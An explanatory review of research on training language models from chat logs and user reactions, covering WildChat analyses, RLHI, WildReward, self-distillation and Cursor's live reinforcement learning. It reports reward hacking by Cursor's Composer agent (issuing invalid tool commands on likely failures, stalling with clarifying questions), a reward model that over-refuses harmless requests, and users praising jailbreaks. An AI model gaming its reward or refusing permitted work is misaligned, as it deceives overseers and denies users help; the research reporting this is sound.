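Variety is the main argument for taking requests from logs, and Jin and colleagues tried to measure it. They sampled 500 conversation contexts from each of three datasets and had an OpenAI model turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The diversity of a sample of $n$ texts is then the average distance between the embeddings $v_i$ and $v_j$ of every pair:

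$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

Identical texts would score 0, and texts with nothing in common would score about 1. WildChat scored 0.865. HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded answers from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored 0.848, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of crowdworkers' conversations, scored 0.751.

Paid annotators graded the answers in HelpSteer2, which Jin and colleagues present as annotated data, but most of its prompts came from users. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that over 95% of the prompts were from ShareGPT. They discarded ChatGPT's replies to avoid licensing problems, sorted the users' requests into about 1,000 topics, and sampled evenly from each. The scores of 0.865 and 0.848 are therefore both for prompts written by users. Only the comparison with HH-RLHF is between users and people paid to write prompts, and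 there the users' requests were clearly more varied.

The score measures only how far apart the requests are, so random text would do well on it. Sampling evenly across topics also raises the score, and Jin and colleagues had also cleaned their WildChat sample, removing formulaic prompts and users with more than 100 conversations.

HelpSteer2 also shows that paid grading can narrow the range of prompts a dataset covers. Its annotators were fluent in English but had no expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues removed every prompt in another language and tried to filter out prompts containing code. Logs contain many prompts of both kinds, but annotators can grade only those they understand.

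Raw logs are less varied than their size suggests. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found two large blocks of highly specific prompts in the bigger WildChat release, one based on a recipe for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023. To prepare WildChat for training, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* filtered 838,000 conversations by language and dropped any whose opening message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This left 301,396 conversations, or 36%.

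Individual users repeat themselves too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users. They separated what each person asked for from how they phrased the request, such as "please write me a" or "I want you to". People settled on a few phrasings within a handful of sessions and kept using them for very different tasks. Phrasings from a user's earliest sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often than others. A thousand conversations from one person can therefore cover many tasks but include few of the ways other people would ask.

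Over many conversations, a log also shows what a particular person likes. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. About 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% beginner-level ones, while 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% short ones. Annotators applying one set of guidelines would have to choose a single level of expertise and a single length. But these preferences are guesses based on what people typed, and the model may mistake a user who often asks for help with formal letters for one who wants to be addressed formally.

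### How often users react

A user's reaction is the part of a transcript that nobody can recreate by running the model again. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages into five types.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36.3% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
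| Praise | 1.25% | 1.7% |

The right-hand column is more useful because users have nothing to react to in their first message. The left-hand column also seems to exclude conversations that ended after one exchange. If 27% of messages are first requests, the average conversation has 3.7 user messages, but Jin and colleagues report an average of 2.54 for WildChat. With the short conversations included, renewed attempts with feedback would be closer to 22% of all messages.

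*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found about half as much criticism in the same source. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, classified 10,000 WildChat follow-ups as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

Most of this difference probably comes from the instructions to the two classifiers. GPT-4o was given only the user's first request and the later message, without the chatbot's reply, and had to decide whether the user was trying the same task again. Under this test, almost any message on the same subject counts as feedback. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user who is inventing a fictional world asks what wearing a hood signifies there, then asks how different social classes see it. They count the second question as feedback, although the user may have been happy with the first answer. The other classifier was also given the reply, but it was instructed to require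 explicit evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and to treat a plain follow-up question as neutral.

About 14% of the neutral messages that Peng and colleagues checked by hand were follow-up questions related to the previous answer. That is about 11% of all follow-ups, and adding them to the 17% closes more than half of the gap. The researchers had also removed queries of fewer than five words, which may have excluded short complaints such as "that's wrong".

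Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled whole conversations by hand and found much more feedback. They counted praise, rephrased requests, remarks that an answer was wrong and requests for missing detail as feedback. In 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. These samples are small, and an earlier study had selected the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback. Still, Jin and colleagues found the same trend, with renewed attempts making up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. People who got what they wanted have mostly left by then, so long conversations over-represent tasks that were difficult or went badly.

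How much feedback WildChat contains depends on whether a request for more is treated as criticism, so these counts do not settle the question. A developer who treats such requests as criticism gets more training examples, but some of them will correct answers that the user liked.

The words of a reaction can also carry much more information than its label. On an evenly matched pair, a preference vote carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. A label that is neutral 82% of the time, negative 17% and positive 1% carries at most 0.74 bits on average. Jin and colleagues found that renewed attempts with feedback averaged 272 characters, which is long enough to include a specific correction, such as that the rug is wool.

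### When users praise an answer

Praise is rare in chat logs and comes from an unusual mixture of conversations, so it is a less trustworthy signal than it looks. From each collection, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them with an automatic toxicity filter. In both collections, the prompts that had led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random sample. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and some users praised each harmful answer to encourage the next.

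Liu and colleagues also had a model rate prompts from both collections on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. LMSYS prompts averaged 0.311 overall, but those that led to praise averaged 0.181. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise averaged 0.331, slightly above the overall 0.314, and were far more likely to call for creativity. Praise there may partly reflect how much people enjoy having a story written for them. LIMA's hand-picked prompts averaged 0.316 on the same scale, so ordinary requests were about as demanding as the curated ones.

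Complaints have a similar problem. Peng and colleagues noticed that users also complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, so a developer who treated every complaint as a sign of a bad answer would train the model to comply. However, most negative feedback is evidently about poor answers. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group they examined, and were no more common before complaints than before other messages.

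### Finding feedback automatically

A company cannot have people search millions of conversations for corrections, so it needs a model to find them. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, against their own labels. Precision is the share of messages flagged by the model that contain feedback, and recall is the share of all feedback that the model flags.

| Input | Precision | Recall |
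|---|---|---|
| Short excerpts of three messages | 100% | 69.2% |
| Whole conversations | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The excerpts were an easy test because each ended in feedback, which left few chances for a false alarm. The second row is closer to what a company faces. If a set of conversations contains 100 messages with feedback, a detector with these scores finds 36 of them and also flags 23 messages without any. When the detector also had to separate complaints from praise, its precision on whole conversations was 30% for complaints and 26% for praise.

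Newer models should do better. Peng and colleagues checked a sample of 200 by hand and judged gpt-oss-120b's positive and negative labels mostly right. But part of the difficulty is that people disagree about the labels, and a detector can't match two people who label the same message differently. When two of the researchers labelled 54 conversations independently, their kappa was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind.

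### What the log leaves out

Users often give no feedback when a conversation goes wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A developer who relied only on complaints would have seen the remaining 12%. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops abruptly and without explanation.

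The 79% overstates how often people keep quiet about a bad answer. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent a single request and got a single reply, so they never wrote anything that could have contained a complaint. In longer conversations, only 50% of failures were invisible. The failure rate also depends on a model's judgement. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of labels when they read the transcripts themselves. They agreed on 94% when both worked from the same summary of warning signs tagged by AI models, but a shared summary would make them agree even where it was wrong.

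Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-turn requests. The new answers failed much less often. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw these answers. How often people complain about current models' mistakes remains an open question that companies with recent logs are better placed to answer.

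Silence is hard to interpret because both satisfied and dissatisfied users may leave without comment. Jin and colleagues say praise is scarce because people often end a conversation once they have what they need. A developer who treats every departure as a success will reward bad answers, while treating every departure as a failure will penalise good ones. Asking users what they are thinking would help. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected users' thoughts alongside their conversations and found that the thoughts differed from the messages, were hard for language models to infer, and helped to predict what a user would do next.

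Even a satisfied user may not know whether the advice was good. People who ask about a medicine, a tax rule or a contract usually do not know the answer, and may find out only weeks later, if ever, that the chatbot was wrong. Potts and Sudhof call one of the most common failures they identify the "confidence trap", in which the model confidently states something false and the user accepts it. If the user then says thank you, the log contains a false answer with a positive label. Users are the best judges of their own circumstances and of whether an answer is what they wanted, but a developer still needs a physician to check whether a medical claim is true.

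A log covers only the people who use the product and the tasks they think it can do. OpenAI's customers, for example, seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar when WildChat's users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and began to vary their phrasing again. People who gave up after one bad answer contribute a single conversation, and people who cannot afford the service, distrust it or speak a language it handles badly contribute none. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that collections of chats have recognisable signatures that reflect who took part, when and why. Combining several logs widens the range of users, but a developer who wants to learn what non-users need has to ask them, and will probably have to pay for their time.

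## How can a model be trained on chat logs?

Suppose a user types, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and a chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." A human reader can see that the answer was correct but should have been just "YES." A training algorithm cannot use the complaint until it is converted into a pair of answers, a score, or a target probability for each word. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this exchange to illustrate a method that works word by word. Other researchers have turned similar complaints into pairs and scores.

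### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In one version, User-Guided Rewrites, GPT-4o first classifies the user's message as feedback on the answer or a new request. A Llama model then uses the conversation, including the complaint, to revise the answer, in this case presumably to "YES". The revised answer becomes the preferred one in a preference pair, and the original, "YES, water is wet", the rejected one.

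RLHI also uses a persona, a short summary of a user's apparent preferences that a language model writes from that person's past conversations. Here it might read "wants short answers and expects exact formats". The persona $p$ goes into the prompt, and training by direct preference optimization (DPO) then increases

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x, p)}\right)$$

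where $y^{+}$ is the rewrite, $y^{-}$ is the original answer, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Apart from $p$, this is ordinary DPO. With the persona in the prompt, the model can learn to answer "YES" to this user and still give a full sentence to someone who likes explanations.

RLHI's other version, User-Based Rewards, doesn't require a user complaint, which most requests never receive. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scores each one based partly on the persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. Jin and colleagues generate new answers as training proceeds, so the pairs always come from a version of the model close to the current one.

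The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 80% of WildChat and kept the rest for testing. Both versions of RLHI followed instructions and suited individual users better than the baselines did, and a study with human judges found the same trends. User-Based Rewards also reached a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than any baseline. This test uses a model to judge answers to standalone requests against fixed reference answers, and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

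The 77.9% result is weak evidence about the value of user feedback. AlpacaEval's requests come without user history, so the test cannot show whether an answer suits a particular person. The training labels came from Athene-RM-8B. WildChat's users supplied the requests and, through the personas, some indication of their tastes, but did not choose between the answers.

The other main result is that User-Guided Rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, though the feedback came from simulated users. Jin and colleagues found no open collection of real people correcting a model's reasoning on hard problems, so they simulated one using PRM800K, a set of model-written mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. They took 10,000 faulty solutions and added to each a message from an imaginary user, who might point out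 that step 3 seemed to contain an error but never gave the correct answer.

Every error location in this experiment therefore came from curated annotation. The 5.3-point gain is good evidence that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but not that chat users provide this information, since someone who can find the faulty step in a competition problem probably has less need to ask a chatbot about it. Jin and colleagues report that user guidance also helped in their other experiments, though researchers dispute how much the content of feedback adds.

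### Scoring answers by the user's reaction

A log usually contains only one answer to each request, so a method that needs pairs of answers has to create the second one. Peng and colleagues avoid this with WildReward, a reward model that learns from single answers. They sort each user's reaction into one of five levels. The table applies these levels to the answer "YES, water is wet". All the reactions in it are invented except the original complaint.

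| Level | Score in training | Possible reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | 1 | "This is useless." |
| Error correction | 2 | "I said YES or NO only." |
| Neutral ambiguity | left out | "What is 27 × 4?" |
| Positive engagement | 3 | "Is ice wet too?" |
| Explicit satisfaction | 4 | "Perfect, thanks." |

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b assigns the levels, with instructions to choose "neutral" unless the evidence is strong. Discarding the neutral cases left about 186,000 examples from WildChat.

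Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as mild praise, because it suggests the user is engaged. Jin and colleagues often treat one as a sign that the answer fell short, as they did with the question about hoods in a fictional world. Under WildReward's categories, the answer before that question would probably score 3 out of 4. The same message can therefore train one model to avoid an answer and another to favour it. Neither project asked the users which reading was right.

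Because praise is so rare, Peng and colleagues also searched the neutral messages for more. If a neutral message closely resembled one with positive feedback within two turns, they relabelled it as positive. They checked 20 cases by hand, and the rule held in 18. The rule added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies that about 55,000 of the 186,000 examples are positive.

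The levels have an order but no fixed spacing. An explicit rejection is worse than a correction, but nobody knows by how much. WildReward therefore learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each answer: will the reaction rank above level 1, above level 2, and above level 3? Its training minimises the ordinal loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Bigl[ \mathbb{1}(y>k) \log P(y>k \mid x) + \bigl(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\bigr) \log\bigl(1 - P(y>k \mid x)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

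where $y$ is the level of the reaction and $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the reaction ranks above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The input $x$ contains the conversation, the request and the answer, but not the reaction, which the model has to predict.

The complaint about "YES, water is wet" has level 2, so the right responses to the three questions are yes, no and no. If WildReward gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, the loss is 0.51. If it instead gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, probabilities that predict a happy user, the loss is 2.63 and training makes a larger correction. The final score for an answer is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, which is 2.25 for the more accurate prediction.

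### WildReward against annotated pairs

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of WildReward, starting from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They compared them with eight reward models of a kind typically trained on large sets of preference pairs. The largest of the eight had 70 billion parameters. For each test, the table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter WildReward picked the better answer, and how often the best of the eight other models did.

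| Test | WildReward-8B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward loses on five of the seven tests. Its average of 73.1 falls between those of the two competing 70-billion-parameter models, 74.3 and 71.9. That is a strong result for a much smaller model trained without annotated pairs.

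The two tests WildReward wins both concern factual correctness. The hard part of RM-Bench checks whether a reward model can pick the factual answer when length and style favor the wrong one. Athene-RM-8B, which supplies RLHI's rewards, scored 51.4% on it, where random guessing would score 50%. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does better because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

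The underlying model may also explain the difference. Qwen3 is newer than the models that most of the rivals are built on, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so WildReward may have started with more factual knowledge. The comparison doesn't include a version of Qwen3-8B trained on annotated pairs, which would separate the two explanations.

Peng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size, the dataset with more users produced the better reward model. This favours logs over annotation by a small group, such as the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT. However, more users also make more varied requests, so the gain may come from those rather than from a wider range of opinions.

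WildReward is more often right about which of two answers is better when it scores them far apart, so a developer could accept those rankings and send pairs with similar scores to people. Peng and colleagues used its scores to train an assistant with DPO and report significant improvements in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing.

### Users who dislike proper refusals

Users also complain when a model properly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b find the negative labels given to such refusals. This step corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. To measure the effect, they retrained the 4-billion-parameter WildReward without this correction, without the search for extra positive examples, and without either. The table gives accuracy on the normal part of RM-Bench.

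| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Refusal is right | Helpful answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| No extra positives | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| No refusal correction | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Neither | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without the correction, the reward model's accuracy on cases where the assistant should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model usually scored compliance with dangerous requests above refusal.

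The correction lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is right, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The uncorrected model favoured answering almost everything, while the corrected one preferred a refusal on 28% of harmless requests. The correction is still worth having, since the average of the two columns is 81.2% with it and 62.8% without it. But much of its effect was to shift the model towards refusing, and some users would get needless refusals.

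The 572 labels may be enough to do this because refusals are rare in chat logs, as Liu and colleagues found, and people seldom thank a chatbot for turning them down. The labels may therefore make up a large share of what the reward model learns about refusing.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the results evidently shift a good deal with small changes in the data. Removing the extra positive examples alone lowered accuracy on proper refusals by 22 points, although those examples have no obvious connection with refusing. The effect of the refusal correction, however, was almost three times as large.

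Collecting more chats would not reduce this bias, because the number of angry users would grow in proportion to the log. Someone has to decide which refusals are proper, and here that judgement came from a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

### Learning from the complaint word by word

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the complaint without writing a new answer or training a reward model. They have one model assess the answer in the log twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's complaint, described as a future message that should guide the reply. For each token $y_i$ of the answer, they calculate

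$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's follow-up and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. If the complaint makes a token more likely, $A_i$ is positive and training makes the token more likely in future. If the complaint makes the token less likely, training does the opposite. The table shows the calculation for the start of "YES, water is wet", with invented probabilities.

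| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |

Training would make "YES" slightly more likely and a comma after it much less likely. Other continuations, including the end of the answer, would become more likely instead. If the developer had only a thumbs-down for the whole reply, training would make "YES" less likely too, even though it was correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation because the model learns to imitate what it would have written if it had seen the complaint. After training, it should give the shorter answer without the complaint.

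Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer, and these have little effect on training. In one example, a user asks for a friendly work email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second question hardly changes the probability of any word in the email, so $A_i$ stays near zero. When the user instead asks for a formal rewrite, $A_i$ is large and negative for words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The researchers selected these exchanges as illustrations.

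Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the user's own hidden reward. They assume that the model updates on the follow-up according to Bayes' rule, giving more probability to answers that would have made that follow-up more likely. The YES-or-NO example does not fit this assumption. People say "I said YES or NO only" after receiving a sentence, not after receiving a bare "YES", so by Bayes' rule the complaint would make the sentence more probable. The method works here because the model treats the complaint as an instruction. The case for self-distillation therefore rests on experiments.

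The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. About 14,000 of these had at least one follow-up, and they yielded 50,000 exchanges for training. The table gives scores for four models before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (instructions) | Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
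|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after demonstrations | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Only one score fell by more than 0.1 points, Qwen3-4B's result on mathematics and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret the follow-ups. Qwen3-4B also had by far the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval. The researchers had chosen the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, using Qwen3-4B and then applied it to the other three models. Those three gained 0.9 to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, which is a better guide to what another developer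 could expect without further tuning.

Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the log's answers directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5, which is weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person. In one test, a simulated user who liked short, casual answers suited to beginners commented on Qwen3-4B's summaries. The judge preferred the adapted model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 comments, and over 95% after 200. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 comments, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence over 1,500 exchanges without losing the earlier ones.

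Both experiments used language models to simulate the users and judge the results, and in the summary test one model did both. The simulated users also reacted to every answer according to a fixed profile. Real users often don't react, so adapting to them would probably take many more conversations.

The method has no equivalent of WildReward's correction for refusals. If a user objects to a proper refusal and the model reads the objection as an instruction to comply, training will make refusal less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation does not distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, so the model can weigh the user's message against them.

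### Learning from what users do

The code editor Cursor gathers most of its feedback from users' actions rather than their words, and its engineers have published unusually specific accounts of how they train models on live use. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

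One of these models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

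$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The developer can therefore set how cautious the model is by choosing the rewards, and needs no separate model to predict acceptance. The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

To learn from these rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. In a given state of the code $s$, the model chooses an action $a$, such as a particular suggestion or silence, and receives the reward $R$. Training moves the model in the direction

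$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

which makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. The average has to be over actions of the model being trained. Each update makes the earlier data slightly out of date, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects fresh reactions. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. If programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement was mostly a reduction in unwanted interruptions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality because a programmer can accept code that contains a bug.

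Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out longer tasks such as editing several files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. Before release, the new version must pass standard tests, so that a change that pleases users does not seriously worsen performance elsewhere.

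Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The first measure is more informative than how often users accept suggestions, because it reflects whether programmers kept the code after working with it.

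Live training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. At first, the engineers excluded examples from training if Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failure. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In another case, the reward depended partly on the edits that Composer made. Asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a bad edit, so Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, as it would have been for the owner of the wool rug, but this reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking. The rate of edits fell until engineers changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than simulated tests do, since people who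 need working code will not put up with them. Even so, engineers monitoring the system had to find the cause.

Cursor has used more than user reactions to train its later models. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method close to self-distillation that uses constructed hints instead of user messages. For example, if the agent calls a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point. It then trains the agent to choose as it would have with the reminder. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a program, and the model has to rebuild the feature and pass the original tests.

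Logs have also been used for training on a much larger scale. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the 2026 model it built with SpaceXAI was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers work with code and agents. The training mixture also included research papers and high-quality science and engineering tasks. For reinforcement learning, engineers specified difficult problems and how to verify solutions, and groups of AI agents built the test environments. Cursor does not separate the effects of these sources, so it is unclear how much the logs contributed to Grok 4.5's performance.

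### How raw are the logs?

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their training data as raw user conversations, and Jin and colleagues describe learning directly from conversations in the wild. But both projects, like the others, involve many steps between the log and the finished model.

| Method | What selects or sorts the data | What decides whether an answer was good |
|---|---|---|
| RLHI, User-Guided Rewrites | GPT-4o, a reward model and a further quality filter | the user, but the reward model can veto a rewrite |
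| RLHI, User-Based Rewards | a curated pool of prompts | Athene-RM-8B, guided by the persona |
| WildReward | gpt-oss-120b | the user, except on proper refusals |
| Self-distillation | WildFeedback's selection of conversations | the model's own reading of the follow-up |
| Cursor's live training | engineers' reward rules and release tests | the user's actions |

These components differ in how much of the user's judgement they preserve. When gpt-oss-120b classifies "I said YES or NO only" as error correction, it only has to interpret the user's own verdict on the answer. When a reward model compares "YES" with "YES, water is wet", the verdict comes from the model instead. Peng and colleagues include Athene-RM among the reward models that developers typically train on large collections of preference pairs. If the people who labelled those pairs liked complete sentences, the reward model may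 score "YES" below the original, and the rewrite would be rejected.

Filtering the logs also improves results. Jin and colleagues found it essential for using noisy conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat the same size as the WildFeedback data, which was selected for feedback. With the random sample, the gain on AlpacaEval was 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and the score for mathematics and code fell by 0.6 points instead of rising by 1.5. The researchers point out that companies have enough conversations to discard most of them, and WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat.

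All three research projects also depend on models that can already follow instructions. A model fresh from pretraining could not reliably revise an answer or classify a complaint. The assistants used here learned to do so in post-training, where curated annotation has been a standard source of data. The logs therefore build on earlier training with curated data, and these experiments do not show that logs could replace that data from the start.

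A developer can pay once for the human annotation needed to train a classifier and then run the classifier on millions of chats, whereas it must pay contractors for every further label. But the classifier repeats its mistakes across all those chats, including labels that penalize proper refusals.

### Small models and old logs

The academic experiments trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Larger models could gain more, because they interpret complaints more accurately and write better revisions, or less, because they make fewer mistakes that an ordinary user would notice. Kleine Buening and colleagues found smaller side effects with 8 billion parameters than with 4 billion, but two sizes are too few to predict the effect on a frontier model.

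Logs also go out of date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so users were complaining about faults that a newer model may not have. In self-distillation, an unbiased update would also require the probability that the original model gave each token, which the logs do not contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to estimate these probabilities by training a model on the old answers, but this made no meaningful difference in early tests. Cursor avoids both problems by training each version on reactions to its own recent output, but only a company with a live product can do that.

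None of these projects compared logs with expert annotation on an equal budget. Jin and colleagues compared RLHI with versions that lacked the user's feedback or persona, Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, and Peng and colleagues compared finished reward models that differed in size, starting model and data. A direct test would train two copies of one recent model, one on the reactions of that model's own users and the other on experts' labels of answers to similar requests. Both copies would have the same budget, which for the first would include filtering and safety checks. New users would then judge how well each copy served them, and specialists who had labelled none of the training data would check whether the copies' answers were true.

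## Does user feedback tell a strong model anything new?

The rug owner's complaint said that the rug was wool and that oxygen bleach can damage wool. A strong model probably learned the fact about bleach, which matters to many people, in pretraining. No model could have known what this rug was made of, but that matters only to its owner. If most complaints are like this, a developer with a better model could ignore the feedback and have that model answer the users' questions again. Two research groups have tested whether the complaints add anything and reached opposite conclusions.

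### New answers with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat in which their detector had flagged a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, answer each request twice, once given only the request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two answers.

When the reward model was given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of the LMSYS cases and 9% of the WildChat cases. This is not surprising, since advice about wool looks odd in reply to a question that never mentions it. But even when the reward model was also given the complaint, it preferred that answer only 48% and 44% of the time. The answers written without the complaint beat the original ones in 81% to 90% of comparisons, so most of the improvement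 came from using a better model.

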